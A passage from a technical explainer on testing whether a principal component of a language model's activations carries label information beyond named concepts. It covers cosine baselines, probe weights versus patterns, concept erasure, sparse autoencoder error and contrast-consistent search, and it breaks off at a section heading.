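and the share of u's squared length inside the subspace is

uᵀPu = cᵀG⁻¹c

Here c lists the cosines between the component and the named directions, and G lists the cosines between each pair of named directions. The team in the invented example has c but has not yet computed G.

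For a uniformly random direction, the share averages k/d, which is 0.07 per cent for three named directions in 4,096 dimensions and 2.4 per cent for a hundred. With 4,096 linearly independent named directions, the share is always 100 per cent, so a long enough list will account for any component.

When two named directions are nearly parallel, such as two estimates of the certainty direction, their difference may be only estimation error, but it still adds a full dimension to the named subspace. A component that happened to lie along that dimension would seem to be explained. Dimensions that exist only because two columns of W differ slightly have small singular values, so a team can drop them before projecting.

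The team can also compare scores, by fitting a linear regression of the component's scores on the named directions' scores and measuring the share of variance it explains. In the example with variance 100, the named directions account for 1 per cent of the component's squared length but 50 per cent of the variance in its scores. With k named directions and n statements, the regression explains about k/(n − 1) of the variance by chance on the statements used to fit it. With 200 statements, that is 1.5 per cent for three named directions but 50 per cent for a hundred, so the team should measure the fit on held-out statements.

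Principal angles extend the comparison to two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. When two components have nearly equal variances and only the plane they span is stable, a team can use these angles to compare that plane with the named subspace.

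In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) used principal angles to compare what a model encodes with what it answers. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, and treated each probe's weights as a subspace. On the three benchmarks where the two disagreed most, the average principal angle rose from 60–80 degrees in the middle layers to nearly 90 in the later ones. Random subspaces gave about 88.7 degrees, so by this measure the two subspaces had become unrelated.

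They also projected the activations onto each subspace and compared the results using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when the same inputs are similar in both representations. CKA was between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 0.2 or less for random subspaces. The projections were clearly related even where the subspaces were almost perpendicular, much as the scores had a correlation of 0.71 at 84 degrees.

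### A probe's weights and a concept's pattern

A small cosine can also arise because the named direction and the component are different kinds of direction. A probe's weights specify how to read a concept from the activations, while the concept's pattern specifies how the activations change when the concept is present. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the two can differ greatly.

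In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, so the weights are (1, −1). Both sensors get equally large weights, but the pattern is (1, 0) because the second sensor records none of the signal.

In another of their examples, two classes have means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only on the first channel. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class. Linear discriminant analysis raises the correlation to 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2). It gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though the classes don't differ on it, because the second channel can be used to cancel noise in the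 first.

Haufe and colleagues also give a way to convert weights into a pattern. For a single probe, it comes down to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data:

a ∝ Cw

In the example, this correctly turns (1, 2) into (1, 0). *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the conversion to find which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder.

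In this example, the variance between the classes and the variance within them add up to 3.27 on the first channel. PCA would then find a first component about 5 degrees from the pattern and 69 degrees from the probe's weights. A team that had used this probe's weights as the named direction for the class would compute a cosine of 0.36 and might report that the component only partly resembles the concept, even though the component's scores and the probe's scores have a correlation of 0.90.

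The component is close to the pattern because of a general property of PCA. Multiplying any component u by the covariance matrix C leaves its direction unchanged (Cu = λu), so its weights and its pattern point the same way. A probe's weights usually tilt away from unrelated variance, and so away from the directions that PCA picks first. A team comparing angles should therefore use each named concept's pattern, while a team comparing scores can use the weights.

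Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction in image classifiers. When a concept is either present or absent, its pattern is the difference between the mean activations with and without it. To get a known direction for comparison, they controlled the concepts in the pictures by printing timestamps on some skin-cancer images, brightening some X-rays of hands, and generating cartoon birds with or without a particular part. The true direction for each picture was the change in its activation when they added the concept. The pattern was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets. The weights separated the pictures better, as expected, but they also changed with the scale of individual activation values, which researchers often leave unadjusted.

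This comparison somewhat favours the pattern, because the true direction was itself a difference between activations. The pattern also has a weakness, because a difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the certain-sounding statements in the invented example are longer than the others, the certainty pattern will point partly towards length, and a component for length will have a substantial cosine with it. A probe can learn to cancel length if the training data contain enough short statements that sound certain.

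### Named directions that do not match their names

All of these comparisons rely on the names being correct. The average cosine of 0.62 that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found between standard probes and deliberately wrong ones is high compared with the 0.44 between their probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that appear in similar rooms. So the standard probe for an object could resemble a probe for its usual surroundings more than the probes for two related objects resembled each other. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues remark that researchers closely examine directions from unsupervised methods, because these have no names, but rarely question a direction they have named themselves. In the invented example, the team has been suspicious of its component but has accepted the name "certainty" because of the training labels.

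A simple precaution is to fit each named direction twice, on separate datasets, and compare the results. Suppose two fitted certainty directions have a cosine of 0.30. If each is the true direction plus an independent error, each has a cosine of about √0.30, or 0.55, with the true direction. Even a component that exactly matched the true direction would then have a cosine of only about 0.55 with either fitted direction, so the team should compare a component's cosine with 0.55 rather than 1. This calculation overestimates the accuracy of the fitted directions when both datasets share a confound. For instance, certain-sounding statements might be longer in both, and the two directions would then agree partly because both track length.

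### Baselines for uneven activations

A direction fitted to a meaningless concept is more likely to point some ways than others, whereas the chance levels 1/√d and k/d assume that all directions are equally likely. Suppose the team in the invented example assigns the labels "certain" and "uncertain" to its statements at random and takes the difference of means. The result is an average of activation noise, so it tends to point where the activations vary most. It behaves like a draw from a bell-shaped distribution with covariance C, which researchers call a covariance-matched random direction.

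For a meaningless difference of means, the average squared cosine with a principal component is roughly the component's share of the total variance. If the invented component holds 4 per cent of the variance, the cosine will typically be about 0.20. A cosine of 0.10 is then ordinary, although it was six standard deviations from zero under the uniform baseline. Discriminant weights favour low-variance components instead, so their typical chance cosine with a high-variance component is even smaller than the uniform baseline's 0.016. The baseline therefore has to use the same fitting method as the named direction.

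The choice of random directions for comparison can also change whether a correlation looks remarkable. Suppose the earlier component has variance 100 and each of the other 4,095 directions has variance 1. The scores of a uniformly random direction typically have a correlation of about 0.15 with the component's scores, so 0.71 looks remarkable by comparison, but about half of all covariance-matched directions exceed 0.71. The two sets of scores do vary together, but this isn't evidence that the component is related to the concept, because a difference of means for a meaningless concept would correlate with it equally well.

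Indices that compare whole representations have the same problem on a larger scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of indices such as CKA grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. By its formula, two unrelated sets of 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction, would have a CKA of about 0.95. Indices based on nearest neighbours are much less affected, because their chance level depends on the number of neighbours and the number of examples, but not on d.

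Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the pairing of examples between the two representations. They set to zero any score that the shuffled data commonly reach, and they handle a maximum over layers in the same way as the shuffled-label test described earlier. When they applied the correction to the claim that image and language models converge on similar representations as they grow, the convergence largely disappeared for indices of overall similarity, but agreement about which examples are near neighbours remained.

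Covariance-matched directions can fail as a baseline when a few dimensions have very large activations. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found this problem when comparing directions with a three-dimensional "moral subspace" built from differences of means on moral content. One dimension held 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random directions drawn from such a covariance nearly all point along that dimension, so they resemble each other and any subspace that includes some of it. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two random directions was 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B, where no dimension dominated, but 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen, which is so high that hardly any real match could exceed it.

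The participation ratio gives warning of the problem. If λᵢ is the variance of the i-th principal component, the ratio is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) equals the number of dimensions, d, when all the variances are equal, and 1 when one component has all the variance. Two covariance-matched directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√PR, so PR replaces d in the chance level. Reblitz-Richardson measured a PR of 43 in OLMo, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen.

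The proposed repair is to standardise each dimension by dividing it by its standard deviation, then recompute the named directions and the baseline. This raised the participation ratio to 94 in OLMo, 89 in Llama and 39 in Qwen. In the invented example, the team would also have to run PCA again, because components depend on the scale of each dimension. The new third component might differ from the old one. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson recommends a second repair that removes every dimension with more than 5 per cent of the variance.

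The two repairs, standardising and removing the large dimensions, can lead to opposite conclusions. In one comparison, a direction for refusing requests had a projection of 0.20 onto the moral subspace after standardising, above the controls at 0.10. After removing the large dimensions, its projection was 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no correction to the baseline can settle such a case, and that researchers should measure at another token or with another prompt format. Standardising can also remove differences in variance that are part of the real structure. The evidence comes from one research programme, and the failure itself appeared in two models.

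A test with a sound baseline can still fail to detect a match. At the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, moral directions held out from the subspace projected onto it at only 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for covariance-matched directions was 0.56. The held-out directions should have matched, but their projections were within the range expected by chance. No single dimension dominated there, but the participation ratio was only 14.7, so a three-dimensional subspace covered a large share of the effective dimensions. The team in the invented example could run the same check by fitting a new certainty direction to new statements and projecting it onto the named subspace at the same layer and token. If that direction doesn't stand out from the baseline, the component's small cosines are not evidence that the component lies outside the subspace.

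## Is label information left once the named concepts are accounted for?

In the invented example, the team can check in three ways whether the component contains information about truth beyond what certainty, sentiment and formality provide. It can project the named directions out of the activations, or erase everything that would let a linear classifier recover the named concepts. It can also leave the activations unchanged and predict truth from people's ratings of certainty, sentiment and formality, with and without the component's scores. Each method can show leftover information when there is no new concept, or miss a new concept that exists.

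### Removing directions and erasing concepts

The team projects out the named directions by replacing each activation h with (I − P)h, where P is the projection onto the named subspace, and then trains a probe for truth on what remains. If the probe works, the activations contain label information outside the named subspace. But that information may still belong to a named concept, because activations can still encode a concept after the direction named after it is removed.

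In the two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes differ only on the first channel, but the best probe has weights proportional to (1, 2) and a correlation of 0.92 with the class. Projecting out the probe's weights leaves the direction (2, −1), which still has a correlation of 0.79 with the class. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), reduces the correlation to zero.

Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) repeats the removal. Each round trains a linear classifier for the concept on the remaining activations and projects out the classifier's weights. The rounds stop when a new classifier does no better than chance. In the two-channel example, the second round would delete the only remaining direction, although removing (1, 0) would have been enough. Unnecessary rounds remove other information, which may include information about the label.

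LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, erases the concept in one step. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, give its projection as

P = W⁻¹UUᵀW

Here W whitens the activations, S is the covariance between the activations and the concept's labels, and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the column space of WS. LEACE replaces h with (I − P)h. For a concept with two values, it applies a probe's weights to h and subtracts the result along the difference between the two class means.

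After this step the covariance between the activations and the concept is zero, so every value of the concept has the same mean activation. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Losses such as cross-entropy are convex, so replacing the classifier's outputs for each value of the concept with their average can't increase the loss. Because the mean activations are the same, these averages are also the same, so the result is a constant guess.

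If the team erases the ratings of all three named concepts and can still read truth linearly, the remaining information must involve a part of truth that no linear combination of the ratings predicts. That is stronger evidence than a probe that still works after a projection. However, LEACE can remove too much. If every true statement in the set sounds certain and every false one doesn't, erasing certainty erases all linear information about truth, even if the model has a separate truth direction.

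### Whether a subspace holds the whole concept

Naowarat and colleagues propose four probe-based measures for checking a concept's subspace. Two measure containment. Retention is a probe's accuracy on the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is its accuracy outside. The other two measure disentanglement from a second concept. Purity is a probe's error rate on the second concept inside the subspace, which should be high, and interference is its error rate on that concept after the subspace is removed, which should be low.

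They tested gender and profession in the language model BERT, using short biographies with 28 professions. The subspaces found by logistic regression and by LEACE both retained as much information about each concept as the full activations did. Almost no information about the concept remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a great deal remained outside the one from logistic regression. More than one subspace can therefore hold the same concept, so the component in the invented example could be a second copy of certainty. To check, the team can project out its certainty direction and train a new certainty probe on the remainder. If that probe succeeds, the leftover information about truth may be information about certainty.

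The guarantee for LEACE applies only to the data used to compute the projection. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a 40-dimensional subspace for speaker identity in the speech model HuBERT from 40 speakers, then tested it on 40 others and found substantial leakage. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers reduced the leakage only a little. Adding dimensions reduced it further, but the larger subspaces also contained more information about the sounds being spoken. The team therefore needs separate statements to estimate the subspace, train the probes and test them, which would leave about 67 for each.

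Label information can remain even when the correct subspace is removed. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy language in which the verb "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Removing the direction for number leaves the direction for the choice of verb, which still reveals the number completely (0.88 bits of information). This information would fall to zero only if the verb were deleted as well. Guerner and colleagues therefore measure information after pairing the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another, which breaks the correlation between the two parts. In the invented example, a topic that people usually discuss with certainty could play the same role as the verb.

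### Predicting the label from ratings

The third procedure avoids errors in the named directions. The team fits a classifier that predicts truth from the ratings, fits another that also uses the component's scores, and compares their losses on held-out statements. With a single named concept z, a label y and component scores s, the linear version of this comparison is the partial correlation:

r(y, s | z) = (r_ys − r_yz r_sz) / √((1 − r_yz²)(1 − r_sz²))

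The component in the invented example has a correlation of 0.6 with truth. If certainty has a correlation of 0.5 with truth and 0.3 with the component, the partial correlation between the component and truth, controlling for certainty, is 0.54, so most of the association remains. If certainty's correlations are instead 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.09.

The result is misleading when the team uses a noisy reading of certainty instead of certainty itself. Suppose that the label equals certainty exactly, and that the named direction and the component both read it with independent noise as large as the signal. Each reading then has a correlation of 1/√2 = 0.71 with the label, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. After controlling for the named reading, the component still has a partial correlation with the label of

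(0.71 − 0.71 × 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.75) = 0.58

This example has only one concept, but two imperfect readings of it predict the label better than one. Controlling for more readings reduces the partial correlation slowly. After controlling for k of them, it is 1/√(k + 2), which is still 0.29 for ten. With 200 statements, it would take about 40 readings before the partial correlation typically stopped being statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A significant result is therefore poor evidence of a new concept unless the team knows how noisy its readings are.

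The team can estimate the noise by fitting the certainty direction twice on separate data. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, half of their variance is signal, and dividing certainty's correlations by √0.5 corrects for the noise. This raises certainty's correlation with the label to 1 and with the component to 0.71, so the numerator of the partial correlation falls to zero. The correction assumes that the errors are independent. Using human ratings would reduce the problem but not remove it, because they also contain errors.

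### Completeness and ELUDE

A completeness score states how much of a prediction a set of concepts covers. A score that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2020 uses accuracy:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_full − A_chance)

If ratings alone gave 70 per cent accuracy, the full activations 90 per cent and guessing 50 per cent, completeness would be 0.5.

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, compute a score from a model's weights instead. The score is 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|², where w is the weight vector for a class in the last layer and w⊥ is the part of w outside all the concept subspaces. It needs no test data but, like the plain cosine, it counts weight along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

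In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how many unnamed dimensions it takes to complete a set of named concepts. They studied a scene classifier, using about 20,000 pictures that people had annotated with the objects and parts in them. The named concepts were 112 attributes, each indicating whether something, such as a bed or a tree, is present.

The method first trains a linear classifier to reproduce the model's predictions from the attributes alone, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It then freezes these weights and adds a second linear term that uses r dimensions of the model's activations. The attributes come first because the activations alone could reproduce the predictions, so training both terms together would leave the attributes unused.

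For indoor and outdoor scenes, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7 per cent of the predictions. A linear classifier trained on all the activations reproduced 97.7 per cent, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as the upper limit, so only 2 percentage points were left to explain.

For 16 types of scene, the attributes reproduced 46.2 per cent of the model's predictions, against a ceiling of 78.0 per cent. Adding four unnamed dimensions raised the figure to over 70 per cent, and adding eight raised it to just over 75. The attributes alone recovered 99 per cent of the "home or hotel" predictions but none for seven other types. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the uneven mix of pictures may be one reason for these differences, so part of the gap may come from the data rather than from missing concepts.

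The eight dimensions are also less striking than they seem. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the activations alone needed 32 dimensions to match the model. But a linear classifier for 16 types depends only on the differences between 16 scores, which use at most 15 dimensions, so the figure of 32 must reflect how the training went. Compared with 15, the attributes reduced the number of dimensions needed by about seven, not 24. The unnamed dimensions also helped to explain 14 finer-grained classifiers built on the same activations, and did so better than random dimensions, which is better evidence that they capture something real.

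ELUDE explains a model's predictions, including its mistakes, rather than the true labels. If the team in the invented example applied it to the model's own judgements of truth, an unnamed dimension might account for the model's errors about, say, famous people. To find remaining label information, the team would have to replace the predictions with the true labels.

### Unnamed dimensions in concept bottlenecks

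A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only those to predict the label. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a few unnamed directions for what the list misses. If f is an image's activation, the rows of W are the named concept vectors and the rows of U are the unnamed ones, the prediction is

ŷ = Ψ_c(Wf) + Ψ_r(Uf)

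where Ψ_c and Ψ_r are linear classifiers. For each batch of images, training first updates Ψ_c using the named concepts alone, then holds it fixed while updating Ψ_r and U. A later stage replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time with concepts from a list of candidates.

The training objective does not prevent the unnamed vectors from overlapping with the named ones. An unnamed vector can therefore improve predictions by measuring a listed concept more accurately, as in the measurement-error example, so the accuracy the unnamed vectors add is an upper estimate of what the list lacks.

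The opposite error can also occur, where the named concepts appear to explain more than they do. In concept bottleneck models, this can happen through "leakage", which usually means that the scores for named concepts carry extra information about the label. Leakage can arise when a model learns concepts and labels together, since the score for "white wings" can shift slightly towards whatever helps to identify the species. Shang and colleagues note that training the concept and label stages independently reduces the problem.

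Ramaswamy and colleagues found what looks like leakage in a bottleneck model that classifies 200 bird species using 112 attributes. A linear classifier given the true attributes reproduced only 29.4 per cent of the model's predictions, barely more than the 26.6 per cent for an ordinary network. Adding eight unnamed dimensions raised the bottleneck model's figure to over 80 per cent. The attribute classifier had only about 17 training pictures per species, which may account for some of the gap. Still, anyone who treated this model's attribute scores as pure measurements of the attributes would miss most of what the scores contain.

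### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also show up in the relations between named ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Going underground shortens both distances, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

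They turn this into a rule about signs. Take two named directions, q₁ and q₂, and an unnamed direction d, and let S be a measure of similarity between −1 and 1. The three are frustrated if

sign S(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign [S(q₁, d) · S(q₂, d)]

Depth and the distances to the two poles are all negatively related to one another, so the product on the right is positive, which breaks the rule. For each pair of named concepts, Parisini and colleagues report the largest absolute product among the unnamed directions that break the rule.

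Correlations can break the rule without a logical contradiction, since three ordinary concepts can all be negatively correlated with one another. The signs for three unrelated directions break it half the time. The size of the product matters more than its sign alone, and the largest product tends to grow with the number of unnamed directions a team searches.

The similarity S is a cosine under a task-weighted inner product, qᵀFd. To obtain F, Parisini and colleagues train a small network to predict the label from the activations, and average

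p(1 − p) g gᵀ

over inputs near its decision boundary. Here p is the predicted probability and g is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activation. Two directions count as similar when small steps along them change the prediction in the same way on the same inputs. If the network were linear, g would be the same everywhere, every similarity would be 1 or −1, and no triple could break the rule. The measure therefore depends on g changing direction from one input to another.

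They also derive how well known concepts can predict a label that depends on both known and unknown ones. In their model, the concepts follow bell curves and the label depends on whether a weighted sum is positive. The best accuracy from the known concepts is

½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

T₁ is the signal in the known concepts, and T₂ measures whether the unknown signal reinforces or opposes it. T₃ is the part of the unknown signal that the known concepts can recover through their correlations with it, T₄ is the part they can't recover, and σ² is noise.

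Suppose one known and one unknown concept have equal weight, T₁ and T₄ are both 1, and there is no noise. The accuracy is 75 per cent if the two concepts are unrelated, 81 per cent if their covariance is 0.5, and 65 per cent if it is −0.5. When the team in the invented example adds the component to its ratings, it can gain only from T₄. An unknown concept that is strongly correlated with certainty could matter a great deal and still leave little residual label information.

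On 600 synthetic datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models. The ordinary networks were about equally accurate whether the unknown concepts opposed or reinforced the known ones. The task-weighted measure was higher on the frustrated datasets, whereas a version with plain cosines didn't reliably distinguish them from the others. However, the label in these datasets depends on a linear sum, so an ideal network's gradient would point the same way for every input and frustration would be zero. The differences must come from imperfections in the trained networks, which makes them hard to interpret. A separate simulation of the traveller's problem, where the label doesn't depend on a linear sum, also favoured the task-weighted measure (p = 0.005, against 0.12 for plain cosines).

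Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns using plumage and shape. In the sarcasm task, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was sentiment intensity. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the model also learned the third (p = 0.0488 each time). Those p-values overstate the evidence because they come from ten rounds of cross-validation whose training sets overlap heavily. The researchers had also chosen triples they knew were frustrated. No one has tested whether the measure can reveal a concept that nobody has thought of.

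### Concepts with several dimensions and exclusive-or

A named concept may take up more than one dimension. Suppose hedged, neutral and emphatic statements have mean activations at the corners of a triangle. A certainty direction from hedged to emphatic misses the perpendicular direction that separates neutral statements from both. If true statements tend to have neutral wording, a component along that second direction would track truth but would still be about certainty.

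Vielhaben and colleagues allow for this by grouping similar activations and fitting a subspace of several dimensions to each group. In tests on an image classifier, they removed the parts of pictures that corresponded to each concept, starting with the most relevant. When they forced the concepts to be at right angles to one another, removing the first reduced accuracy, but removing the rest had little further effect. They conclude that this constraint hides distinctions between related concepts.

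A label can also be a nonlinear function of named concepts. One example is the exclusive-or of two properties, which is true when exactly one of them is present. If certainty (a) and formality (b) are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their exclusive-or corresponds, up to sign, to the product ab, which is uncorrelated with both. If 80 per cent of statements are true when a and b match and 20 per cent are true when they don't, truth has a correlation of 0.6 with ab and zero with each rating.

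A direction for ab can be at right angles to the directions for a and b. It would then remain after projection and LEACE and would improve a linear prediction from ratings, even though certainty and formality completely determine the value of ab. If the statements differ mainly in these two properties, the mean activations of the four combinations span up to three dimensions, one each for a, b and ab. The third principal component in the invented example could be the ab dimension. The team can check by adding products of the ratings to its regression, but the number of pairwise products grows quickly, from three for three concepts to 4,950 for a hundred.

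Researchers disagree about how readily language models represent such combinations linearly. In a 2024 post, Samuel Marks reported that linear probes could read the exclusive-or of apparently unrelated features from a language model's activations. *Truth is Universal* reports a more specific case: in addition to a general truth direction, there is one that tracks the exclusive-or of truth and negation. True statements lie at one end of this direction if they are affirmative and at the other if they are negated.

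Such directions may be by-products of the network's arithmetic. A common type of unit adds its inputs and sets negative results to zero. For inputs a and b, its output is

max(0, a + b) = (1 + a + b + ab)/2

so the product appears alongside the original properties whether or not the model has any use for it. Even an untrained network would contain it.

The ability of probes to generalise suggests that most of these directions are weak. If every training statement is formal (b = 1), then a and ab are identical, and a certainty probe could rely on either. A probe that weighted them equally would compute a + ab, which is zero for every informal statement (b = −1). Probes that work on new kinds of text must therefore rely mainly on a. A by-product spread thinly over thousands of pairs is also unlikely to appear among the first principal components, unless little else varies in the dataset.

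### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can serve as a very long list of concepts once people or models have described its directions. The part of an activation h that the SAE leaves out is the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, where ĥ is the sum of the few directions that the SAE selects for an input. A component's score splits into the same two parts, u · h = u · ĥ + u · e, so the team can check which part tracks the label. Projecting out the whole dictionary instead would usually leave nothing to test, because 16,000 directions usually span every dimension of the activations.

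*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that this error is partly predictable from the original activation. Across 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear function of the activation explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This is what one would expect if the SAEs largely fail to learn certain directions. The SAEs' reconstructions are also slightly shorter vectors than the original activations, but this explains only part of the predictability.

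As SAEs grew, the nonlinear part of their error, which no linear function predicts, stayed about the same size in middle layers, provided that the SAEs used the same number of directions per input. Only the linear part shrank, so Engels and colleagues infer that it contains the features that larger SAEs learn. They tested this by training new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The new SAEs left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and the directions for the linear part were about five percentage points easier to describe automatically. These differences are modest. Restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

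A label-tracking component could therefore end up in the error because the SAE never learned its direction. A component whose scores vary on every input is a likely candidate, since an SAE can use only a few directions for each input. But label information can also remain in the error when the dictionary contains the concept, if the SAE measures it with noise.

The text used to train the SAE also matters. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than general-purpose ones, and a linear function predicted less of their error. An SAE trained on text similar to the statements being studied may therefore capture a component that a general-purpose SAE misses. The 200 statements in the invented example would be far too few to train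 one, as O'Neill and colleagues used about 50 million tokens.

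## Does the component follow the label or something that accompanies it in the data?

The component in the invented example could pass every check so far and still track something other than truth. Suppose that 80 of the 100 true statements mention a famous city, but only 20 of the 100 false ones do. A direction that perfectly separated statements that mention a famous city from those that don't would have a correlation of exactly 0.6 with truth, the same as the component's. Removing certainty, sentiment and formality would not reveal the problem, because fame isn't one of those three named concepts.

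### An early search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a language model represents as true without giving their method any correct answers. They wrote out each question twice, once with each possible answer. For example, a film review appeared once with the label "positive" and once with "negative", so one of the two texts was correct. The activations for the two texts differ partly because the labels are different words. To remove that difference, they subtracted the mean activation of all "positive" texts from the activation of each "positive" text, and did the same for the "negative" ones.

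They then trained a linear probe p to minimise, over all pairs,

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards zero, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for every input. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS) and argued that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

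A simpler variant, which uses no probe, subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, runs PCA on the differences, and classifies each question by the sign of its score on the first component. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this variant answered 70.1 per cent of questions correctly, and CCS answered 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their preference for one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7 per cent. Neither unsupervised method identifies which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which can only raise the figures for those two methods.

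"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports that a CCS probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. The paper concludes that models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task, and that this representation is prominent enough for PCA to find.

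### Banana and shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the CCS conditions without tracking truth. For any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question's position in the file is even, a probe makes both terms of the loss zero if it outputs p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so they also ran experiments.

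The best-known experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means clustering now separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and CCS did so with 100 per cent accuracy for many of its 50 random starting points. A plot of the first three principal components still showed sentiment as a fainter grouping.

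It may seem odd that PCA found the word at all. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so subtracting one from the other should cancel it. A simple model of the activations suggests how it survives. Let ℓ be +1 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative", let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let t be +1 or −1 for the actual sentiment. The label is correct when ℓt = 1. Suppose that, after the means have gone, an activation is

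h = βw u₁ + γℓw u₂ + τℓt u₃

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are at right angles. The difference within a pair is then

h⁺ − h⁻ = 2γw u₂ + 2τt u₃

The word's own contribution, β, cancels, leaving the exclusive-or of label and word, the kind of by-product discussed in the previous section. Its variance is 4γ², and the variance due to truth is 4τ². PCA chooses directions by variance alone, so if γ is larger than τ, the first component separates "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly but does no better than chance on sentiment.

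Such words are unlikely to appear in a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested the methods with a stated opinion. The prompt described an expert called Alice, whose opinion of the review was randomly set to positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may not represent her opinion either, since it could just track whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match.

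The distraction did not always work. In another experiment, the worked examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. The experiments show that an unsupervised method finds truth only when nothing else in the data contributes more variance to the differences, but they don't show that models lack a truth direction.

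*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for models to encode truth. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. A model can predict the next words in such data better if it encodes whether the text so far is true. The transformer first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones along a direction. However, truth correlates with the reliability of the surrounding text in data like these, so the direction could represent either.

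*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on truth can pick up whether a statement is affirmative or negated (its polarity). Its harder tasks also used longer statements, so length could explain the differences it attributes to difficulty.

### Whether someone modified the prompt

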